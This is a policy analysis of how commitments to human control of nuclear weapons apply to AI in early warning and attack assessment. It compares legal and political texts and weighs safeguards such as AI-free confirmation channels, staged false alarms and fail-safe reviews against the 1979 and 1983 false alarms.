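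The exceptions also apply to section 7. Read literally, they would free an autonomous warning program from the nuclear clause because it is not a weapon system. A chatbot that answers an officer's questions might count as neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous, in which case the clause would still cover it. The more automated tool would then face the weaker rule. This looks like a drafting mistake. Most of section 7 restricts surveillance and the use of personal data, and the software that does this work is rarely a weapon system, so a literal reading would defeat much of the section's purpose. Pentagon lawyers or a court would have good reason to read the exceptions more narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by making them apply only to the weapon rules.

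The bill would probably not treat a warning system as a weapon system. It might still bar the Pentagon from taking people out of attack assessment, depending on how lawyers resolve the conflict between section 7 and the exceptions.

### UN resolution 80/23

The only worldwide text specifically about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, but the resolution is not legally binding.

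The resolution applies to systems rather than to actions or decisions, which could give it the widest reach of the existing commitments. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists situational awareness among the functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the Pentagon also treats warning as part of NC3. But the resolution neither defines NC3 nor mentions early warning, so a government could maintain that its satellites and radars belong to a separate system. The preamble expresses concern about AI "hallucinations", misleading outputs and distorted "decision-making environments", so the drafters evidently considered errors of analysis. However, the preamble can only help readers interpret the resolution's demands, not add to them.

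The resolution covers more than the 2022 wording but is less strict. A human on the loop, who oversees a system without having to act on each of its outputs, might satisfy the resolution, whereas the 2022 wording requires human involvement in each critical action.

A second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Software that recommends a strike to a president would not breach such a policy. The NPT reserves the term "nuclear-weapon states" for the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, so India or Pakistan could argue that the paragraph was not addressed to them.

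The preamble quotes the promises of 2022 and 2024 but attributes the first incompletely. It credits the "informing and executing" wording only to France and Britain, although the United States was a joint author of the 2022 paper. It credits the United States only with the narrower promise made alongside China in 2024.

#### The vote and the explanations

On 30 October, Mexico presented the draft at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) and said it would create no new mechanism, process or cost. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the committee's vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Delegates' statements suggest the vote took place on 31 October, though Klare dates it to 6 November. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions and no nuclear-armed state in favour. The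 United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, United States | Against | The text says too little about AI's potential benefits |
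| Russia | Against | The nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' |
| India | Abstained | Key concepts lack an agreed meaning; AI could improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits risks outside NC3 and differences between states' practices |

The Russian, Chinese and Pakistani reasons come from Mennesson and Harjani's summary. Israel explained its votes on two other nuclear resolutions but not on this one.

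None of these governments objected to leaving the decision with a human. France, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected the resolution in their *Explanation of vote* (2025), but repeated their promise about informing and executing in the same paragraph. The vote is therefore poor evidence that these governments want machines to decide. It suggests that the nuclear powers want to stay free to use AI elsewhere in NC3. India came close to saying this when it objected to stigmatising a whole technology.

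Klare connects the American vote with President Trump's aim of dominance in AI. The US delegation warned that month against a global regime to control the technology, but it was explaining why it opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general. It had supported a version of that resolution in 2024.

Some supporters had doubts about the text as well. Switzerland voted for it but complained that it did not address what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field. It abstained on the preamble's paragraph about technical failures because it thought the paragraph confused general digital faults with those particular to AI. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in a failed attempt to win over the nuclear powers. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities.

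#### What followed in 2026

The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether delegates voted on a new text that autumn. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports on an informal three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering of its kind, but that exchange arose from the separate resolution on military AI.

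On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons ended a week-long conference at the UN by calling on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control (*UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026). The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The appeal was not a decision of the General Assembly.

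### Model makers' usage terms

Companies that sell language models to the US military set their own conditions, and the published conditions restrict weapons and surveillance far more than analysis. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped a general ban on military use from its policies but still forbade customers to develop or use weapons with its models. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that allowed selected government customers to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis. It gave advance warning of possible military activity as one example, and kept its ban on designing or using weapons.

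In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of its models. The company insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither exception would prevent a warning centre from using a model to summarise intelligence or draft an assessment for an officer. Contracts for classified work are mostly secret and may contain other conditions, so the public terms only partly show what military customers may do.

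### Coverage compared

In the table, "if critical" means the text covers a step only if that step is critical to informing the decision. "Implied" means the text assumes a human decision without requiring one.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Operative words | Sensing | Assessment | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy | June 2022 | National policy | "human political control" | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
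| British, French and US paper | Aug 2022 | Political promise | "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | If critical | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review | Oct 2022 | Previous administration's policy | "informing and executing decisions by the President" | If critical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul blueprint | Sept 2024 | Political promise | As in the joint paper | If critical | Yes | Implied | Yes |
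| US security framework | Oct 2024 | Executive rule, status unclear | As in the posture review | If critical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement | Nov 2024 | Political promise | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638 | Dec 2024 | Statute, as a policy statement | "execution of decisions by the President" | No | No | Implied | Yes |
| Pakistani statement | 2025 | National policy | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No | No | Yes | No |
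| Chinese white paper | Nov 2025 | National policy | "all relevant weapons systems" | No | No | Implied | Yes |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Dec 2025 | Not binding | "systems" | If part of NC3 | If part of NC3 | Yes | Yes |
| Indian statement | Feb 2026 | National policy | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Russian NPT report | 2026 | National policy | "decisive role" | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
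| US NPT report | May 2026 | Current policy | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HALO Act | June 2026 | Bill | "informing and executing decisions by the President" | Probably exempt | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

Applying each wording to the same hypothetical arrangements makes its effect easier to see. In every arrangement, a president makes the final decision.

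| Arrangement | "Decision" | "Execution" | "Informing and executing" | "Systems" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software deletes doubtful tracks that no operator sees | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless deletion is critical | Probably allowed if someone supervises |
| Software sends its assessment straight to the president | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |
| An officer releases the software's assessment after two seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
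| Software carries out the launch order without crews | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear |

### What the widest wording leaves undefined

An officer who approves an assessment after two seconds probably satisfies the wording of every commitment, because no government has published a standard for the quality of human control. Mennesson and Harjani list how to define control, what oversight means and how to hold people accountable as open questions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. That definition suits a missile battery, but a warning officer selects no targets, so the definition gives no guidance on what the officer must do to be in the loop when "informing" a president.

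None of the commitments sets a minimum time for review, requires the reviewer to see separate sensor data, or protects an officer who disagrees with the software. The HALO Act comes closest, because its section on testing allows evaluators to check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. But that check is optional and would apply only to weapon systems.

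The 2022 texts also leave unclear where "informing" begins. Suppose an analyst at another agency uses a chatbot to write a report about Russian submarines, and a warning officer relies on the report during an alarm months later. The report then helps inform a presidential decision, but the analyst had no reason to regard writing it as a critical action. The texts do not specify whether an action is critical because of its purpose at the time or because of how others later use the result.

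The wording also fits missed attacks badly. If a filter wrongly discards the signal from a real missile, no alert reaches an officer, and perhaps no one informs the president. A government could argue that it had kept a human in the loop for every warning it issued, even though software alone had chosen which events became warnings.

In July 2026, after the NPT review conference, the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states about putting the human-control principle into practice. Each government therefore decides for itself which of its actions are critical and whether its operators control them.

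## Whether and how to extend human control to the analysis

Specialists disagree about whether promises of human control should cover the assessment of an attack as well as the decision that follows it. Caution could also justify keeping AI out of early warning altogether, but several research groups would instead set stricter rules for riskier uses.

### When software has already settled the facts

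*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a hypothetical warning chain that runs automatically from satellites and radars to a high-confidence recommendation, with no person involved before the leader. The leader would technically be a human in the loop, but would know only what the software had reported, and automation bias would make the report harder to doubt. A president who is told that 200 missiles are coming, and has no way to question the report, has the authority to decide but very little to base a decision on. On this reasoning, either human control over the decision already implies some control over the analysis, or governments should widen their promises to include it.

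The most developed version of the argument borrows the term "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it distinguishes real control from a formality. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the idea to software that only gives advice. They would require that the people who receive the advice can:

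- judge whether what the software reports detecting is really there
- form a considered view of its recommendations
- foresee the likely effects of acting on them
- filter out information and advice they do not trust

A good test record does not meet this standard. A classifier may be right 999 times in 1,000, but an officer can't know from that figure whether tonight's alert is the exception. Learned software also makes mistakes that no person would make, and officers often cannot see why it reached a result. They therefore have to check each serious alarm, and Amoroso and colleagues argue that the checking may use up the time that AI saves. If software cut a three-minute assessment to one minute and the check took two, the leader would gain no time. Amoroso and colleagues overstate the problem somewhat, because officers already check conventional displays, and a second team could examine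 the sensor data while the software runs.

Commanders can also create time pressure themselves. Amoroso and colleagues cite investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, in which anonymous Israeli sources said AI systems had increased the number of potential bombing targets produced in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. Israel's military has disputed the reporting. If the reporting is accurate, a person approved every strike but had almost no control over the analysis behind it.

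Amoroso and colleagues think existing international law already supports their standard. A state may use force in self-defence only if force is necessary and proportionate, and a leader who cannot test the claim that an attack is under way cannot properly judge whether force is either. Lawyers still debate whether a state has an excuse if it strikes back in good faith at an attack that never happened. Amoroso and colleagues recommend a treaty or, failing that, changes to national doctrine and military manuals, because few governments read the law this way.

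The hardest objection to extending human control to the analysis is that older software already shapes the evidence officers see. Programs with fixed thresholds have chosen which events reach American officers for decades, and conventional Soviet computers gave the 1983 alarm their highest reliability rating. If human control means that no machine has filtered the evidence, then no country with warning satellites has ever had it. Defenders of the wider norm can reply that engineers can trace conventional code line by line, but an officer with three minutes cannot. A better standard would be whether someone can compare the assessment with evidence that the same software has not processed. This standard applies equally to old and new programs, and officers met it in November 1979.

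### The case for a narrow promise

A wider promise may be too vague to keep. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that governments have yet to specify which actions must stay under human control. In talks on autonomous weapons, Russia called any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" inappropriate. Governments also define NC3 differently. The American definition includes situational awareness and planning, while the Chinese term refers mainly to software for command and control. A shared promise about NC3 could therefore cover radar crews in one country but not in the other.

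By contrast, the United States and China have already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step but say much work remains. Such agreements are now rare. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It suggests that rivals may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions. A narrow promise, of the kind Chris McGuire prefers, also leaves engineers free to use AI to reduce false alarms.

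But a promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision hardly constrains governments. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch, and AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to allow it. Washington and Beijing may have given up an option neither wanted. Their promise is also no easier to verify than one that covers the analysis as well.

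Wider wording can fail for reasons other than vagueness. The United States included the phrase about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions in a draft of its 2023 political declaration on military AI, then removed it when seeking other countries' support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons feared the phrase would legitimise human decisions to use them. Britain, France and the United States still make the wider promise themselves. They could explain what it requires of their own warning centres without waiting for China or Russia to accept it or reopening the narrower agreement with Beijing.

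### Keeping AI out of warning

Few people publicly advocate a complete ban, but the argument for one is serious. Developers have no data from a large nuclear attack, crews would have only minutes to catch a mistake, and nobody could reverse a launch. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. That principle favours holding back from a potentially catastrophic step until there is good evidence that it is safe. Applied strictly, it would exclude learned software from every step between the sensor and the briefing.

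In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, makes a less sweeping proposal for "firebreaks", automatic barriers that block any step towards nuclear use unless a person approves it. Warning software would stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and AI would not select nuclear targets. Disconnection would prevent a warning program from firing a missile, but the program's false assessment could still reach a president by telephone.

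A ban would also exclude tools that might make warning safer, such as Northrop Grumman's false-track filter and any learned detector that picks up a dim missile sooner. Officers would have to rely on older programs, which have also caused false alarms. Agahi warns that analysts may be unable to process the growing volume of satellite and radar data fast enough in a crisis. Su and colleagues add that states fear missing a fast or stealthy strike, which pushes them towards more automation. States would be unlikely to accept a ban that they thought raised that risk.

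It may also be late for a ban. Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped staff interpret large streams of data. The quoted passage does not mention missile warning. Scharre and Depp wrote three months later that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, so much of STRATCOM's use may be outside nuclear operations.

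A narrower ban, which only barred language models from producing the warning centre's formal statement of confidence, would be easier to defend. Governments would lose little by it, because the statement is one of three set answers, which an officer can write without help.

### Rules that depend on the function

Other proposals judge each use of AI separately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* contrasts early warning, where AI could give leaders more time, with tracking other countries' nuclear forces, where it could provoke an arms race. Hruby and Miller advise against automated retaliation but do not reject AI elsewhere. Su and colleagues suggest that national regulators could copy the structure of the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on the providers of riskier systems. The Act itself would not apply, because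 it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a use of AI is less risky if the stakes are small, businesses already use AI for the same purpose, people have time to review the output, and there are clear criteria for success. Operators should also be able to isolate the software and limit the damage if it fails. Software that predicts when a radar part will wear out easily meets these conditions. A program that flags faulty sensors meets most of them, provided that officers still see the suspect data. A language model that drafts an attack assessment fails the conditions on stakes and review time. It may also lack clear criteria for success, since nobody could tell during the attack whether its account of the enemy's motive was right.

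Outsiders would need secret data to apply these categories, because a program's risk depends on its error rates, its place in the chain and who acts on its output, all of which governments conceal from one another. Regulators with security clearances could see this information, but they would be judging their own government's systems. A program's category can also change even if its software doesn't. A classifier is more dangerous in a country that plans to launch on warning than in one that would wait, and an analyst's routine summary may be used as evidence in a crisis.

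Separate rules for each function would still work well alongside a wider norm. The norm's aim would be that someone can test the assessment, and the rules would specify the test required for each use of software. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for a similar move from political principle to operational safeguards.

### What another state could check

Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can watch silos, but neither can reveal what a program does inside a command centre. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers limits on AI in nuclear command fundamentally unverifiable, even with intrusive inspections, because a determined cheat could disguise the code. Baker (2023) is more hopeful, arguing in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, AI agreements need be no harder to verify than the nuclear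 agreements inspectors have already handled. But Baker's argument concerns AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. A track classifier could probably run on far less hardware, in a building that rivals are not allowed to enter.

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools in their command systems to a standing group of government experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also proposes independent audits. Reports would let rivals compare practices and ask questions, but they could not prove that a government had described its system honestly.

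Verification matters less for safeguards against starting a war by mistake, because a government has its own reasons to want them and may adopt them whether or not its rivals do.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Could another state verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation channel free of AI | A software fault that affects every display | No |
| Labels on machine-made content | Machine-written claims that pass as human analysis | Only an ally that receives the reports |
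| Raw data and recorded dissent | Doubts that disappear before the briefing | No |
| Staged false alarms | Crews who accept the software's mistakes | Partly, if observers attend |
| National fail-safe review | Weaknesses that cross organisational boundaries | That it took place, but not what it found |
| Numerical risk ceiling | Safeguards that are too weak in combination | No |
| Launch notices and data exchange | A harmless launch mistaken for an attack | Yes, for launches its sensors detect |
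| Less reliance on launch on warning | Any false alarm that passes the other checks | Partly: silos are visible, but plans are not |

### A confirmation channel free of AI

To build such a channel, engineers would copy each sensor's data before any learned software processed it. Conventional programs would turn the copy into a simple display, and an officer who could not see the AI's conclusion would report whether the sensors showed an attack. The warning centre would then compare the officer's report with the AI's conclusion. Because both channels would run at once, the comparison need not add much time.

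The point where the data split between the two channels is crucial, because if both receive tracks that a learned filter has already cleaned, they share its mistakes. The conventional channel would also be expensive to maintain. SciTec describes machine learning throughout its software for new satellite data, so the Space Force would need a second, conventional program for the same satellites and would have to keep crews practised in using it.

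Commanders would also need a rule for when the AI and conventional channels disagree. Suppose the AI channel detects 99.9 per cent of small attacks and the conventional one 95 per cent. If officers could report an attack only when both channels agreed, they would miss about 5 per cent of small attacks, assuming that the two channels' misses are unrelated. It would be safer to report the disagreement, for example as "AI channel only, not confirmed", and to forbid officers from reporting high confidence until a different kind of sensor had confirmed or ruled out the attack. The leader would then know about a possible attack without mistaking it for a confirmed one.

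### Labels, raw data and dissent

Each machine-written passage would carry a label recording which model wrote it, which sources it used and whether a person had checked them. Such a label could have alerted officials in the case of the Chinese ship in spring 2026, before they prepared to board. But the label is lost when someone retypes the text or reads it aloud, and readers may stop noticing labels if nearly every report carries one. Labels would be more useful if they singled out claims that nobody had checked against a source. The United States and Canada could require them in the warning data they share, where each could see whether the other complied.

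A right to raw data would let the officer who states the centre's confidence open any sensor's raw feed without permission. In three minutes, the officer could check only a few decisive questions, such as whether the radar data contain anything at all.

Recording dissent would protect officers who distrust the software's answer. Amoroso and colleagues note that an officer who overrides software and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. A rule requiring the briefer to pass on any named officer's disagreement could reverse some of this pressure to accept the software's answer. A ten-word dissent would take about four seconds to read. Officers might dissent routinely to protect themselves, so the rule should require a specific reason, such as "no radar confirmation when expected".

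### Staged false alarms

Testers could replay past failures on a copy of the warning system. One exercise might insert simulated missiles into the live display, another corrupt outgoing messages, and a third add sunlight reflected from clouds. Testers would measure what the crew and software reported together, because a classifier's score alone would not show whether officers caught its mistakes. They would also have to include realistic attacks, or crews could pass by dismissing every warning.

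Even if crews correctly dismissed all 30 of 30 staged alarms, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate was below about 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 consecutive successes, and testers would have to repeat many of the trials after a major software update. Shanahan considers exercises crucial but insufficient, because no existing simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis.

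Exercises can cause false alarms, as in November 1979, when simulated missiles on a live system triggered one. Testers need separate equipment, and every piece of simulated data needs a marker that makes the live system reject it. Rivals could exchange unclassified scenarios or invite observers to a demonstration, but the host would choose what the observers saw.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for weaknesses across a country's whole nuclear system that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, traces the term "fail-safe" in nuclear operations to a 1958 US Air Force memo about bombers that took off on alert. Crews would continue to their targets only if they received a specific order, so a radio failure would not lead to an attack. Missile warning needs an equally clear default. A lost sensor feed should reduce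 confidence in the assessment, whereas NORAD was once prepared to treat an unexplained loss during a crisis as a sign of attack.

The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. An independent commission completed the first between 1990 and 1992, and Berghofer credits it with at least leading the Navy to add coded locks to its submarines' missiles later. Congress ordered the second in the defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that campaigned for the second review, notes that it covered tactical warning and attack assessment as well as weapons. Such reviews can therefore examine analysis that is left out of promises to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

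Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet received a briefing on the review, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress was briefed. The group worked with Congress on the mandate, so its account is probably more reliable. The public still cannot tell what the reviewers found or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

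The review also ended before the Space Force accepted its new data-processing software and before the Pentagon's 2026 push to adopt AI. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams calls for new reviews that cover AI explicitly. She doubts that reviewers can still assume, as earlier ones could, that systems behave largely as designed or that engineers can test them adequately. A review team would need both advanced AI developers and nuclear operators, because people in one group rarely understand the other's field.

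None of this requires a treaty. In February 2026 the European Leadership Network and four other organisations issued a joint statement, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*, asking every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, including those against false warning. The signatories included a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former Pakistani army chief and the head of a Chinese research institute. None of them could commit a government, but their support suggests that the idea is not purely Western.

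Other countries could publish more about their safeguards even if they kept the findings secret. Berghofer points to France, whose defence code describes separate chains for carrying out nuclear orders and for ensuring security, and whose government reports to parliament on them. Britain has a group that monitors vulnerabilities in its nuclear forces but publishes little about its work.

A review's independence depends on its members and its mandate. The American commission of 1990 had to consider how to ensure that authorised orders were carried out reliably, as well as how to protect against unauthorised ones. Reviewers with such a mandate might reject a safeguard that slowed a launch, even if it also gave officers time to discover a false alarm.

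### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose that nuclear powers agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example one in ten million a year. Each country could then choose its own mix of people, conventional software and AI, as long as the total risk stayed below the limit. They compare this to a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device.

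Civil nuclear power offers a precedent for numerical risk limits. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. But reactor engineers have long records of how often common parts such as pumps and valves fail, while warning specialists have few serious alarms to study and no record of leaders launching weapons in response to one.

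The proposed limit is far below existing estimates of the danger. Barrett and colleagues put the average risk of inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war at 2 per cent a year, 200,000 times the limit. They estimated the risk of a somewhat different event from uncertain inputs, but even a large error would not account for the difference. A government also could not show from experience that it met the limit, because that would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch.

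Compliance would therefore depend on calculations about safeguards. Suppose software produces a convincing false alarm once a decade, and three independent safeguards each miss one such error in 100. The annual risk is then one in ten million, which is exactly the limit. If two safeguards share a fault and fail together once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 10,000, the risk is ten times the limit. A rival could not check the calculation without learning how the warning system works.

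The exercise may still be useful inside a government, because it requires engineers to list the safeguards and justify their claims that these are independent. Saltini and Pan argue that if confident figures proved impossible, this would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. But an international commitment to a ceiling would add precision without making compliance easier to check.

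### Launch notices and less pressure to fire

Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of strategic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement is separate from New START and survived that treaty's expiry. Warning software could use simple rules to compare a new track with the notice. The notice would first have to reach the warning centre, which Norway's failed to do in 1995.

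Launch notices are the easiest measure to verify because the receiving country can watch the launch. Su and colleagues see promise in agreements that govern observable behaviour instead of hidden technology, and cite US–Soviet accords on incidents at sea and dangerous military activities. The need for launch notices is growing in the Pacific. Perry World House reports that China carried out its third missile test there in July 2026, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024.

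An attacker could use a false launch notice as cover, so officers should treat a launch as the one announced only if it matches the notice in time, place, number and path. A notice also cannot account for an alarm when nothing has been launched. Exchanging live sensor data could help with launches by third countries, but in a crisis neither side would readily believe the other's assurance that its missiles were still in their silos.

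Relying less on launch on warning would help regardless of what caused the alarm. Leaders who expect enough of their forces and communications to survive an attack can wait for radar or the first detonations to confirm it. They also lose less if the system misses a real attack, because they can respond without the warning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that removing vulnerable silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from false indications, though it does not recommend doing so. Supporters of prompt launch would answer that giving up the option might weaken deterrence.

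Su and colleagues think shared concern about AI-generated warnings could open talks on launch on warning, but they find that states are becoming more committed to the posture. They quote a retired Chinese missile-force officer who claimed in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Satellites could confirm that a country had destroyed its silos, but they could not confirm a promise not to launch on warning, and a leader could break that promise within minutes.

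### Replaying 1979 and 1983

Suppose that machine-learning software had combined the sensor data during both alarms, and that each country had adopted all eight measures. In November 1979 the software might well have mistaken the test data for a real attack, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers this almost certain. But the sensors had detected nothing, so the AI-free channel would have contradicted the display.

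American officers made the same comparison at the time, so the package would mainly have preserved an existing check in a more automated system. A label marking the data as simulated might have stopped the alarm sooner, if the live system had rejected labelled data and the fault had not removed the label. Officials conducting a fail-safe review might have questioned the link between the test computer and the live system. Launch notices would have made no difference. Engineers calculating the annual risk would probably have left out this fault, since investigators could not reproduce it afterwards.

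The package would not necessarily have kept the ten fighters and the president's airborne command post on the ground unless commanders had been ordered to wait for direct sensor data before taking precautions. The package would also have worked less well if the simulated data had entered at the sensor sites, before the two channels divided, because both displays would then have shown an attack. Officers would have had to telephone the sites or wait.

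The Soviet alarm of 1983 is a harder test, because the mistake came from conventional software. A channel without AI could have produced the same error if it used the same satellite, and the radars could not have helped for several more minutes. Staged alarms would have helped only if testers had thought, during the satellite system's first year, to include low sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The United States had no launch to announce, and Soviet leaders would have had little reason to believe an American denial.

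Access to raw data would have been more useful, since operators watching the satellite's optical picture saw no plumes. Recording dissent might have had a mixed effect. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he privately thought the chances were about even. A rule requiring him to report his actual confidence would have made his report more honest, but might have alarmed them more. Any record would also have had to be automatic, because Petrov fell behind with his log.

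Less reliance on launch on warning would have given the most protection in 1983. If Soviet leaders had not needed to fire before American warheads landed, they could have waited for radar data even if Petrov had reported an attack. This would not have prevented the alarm or helped Petrov work out what the satellite had detected.
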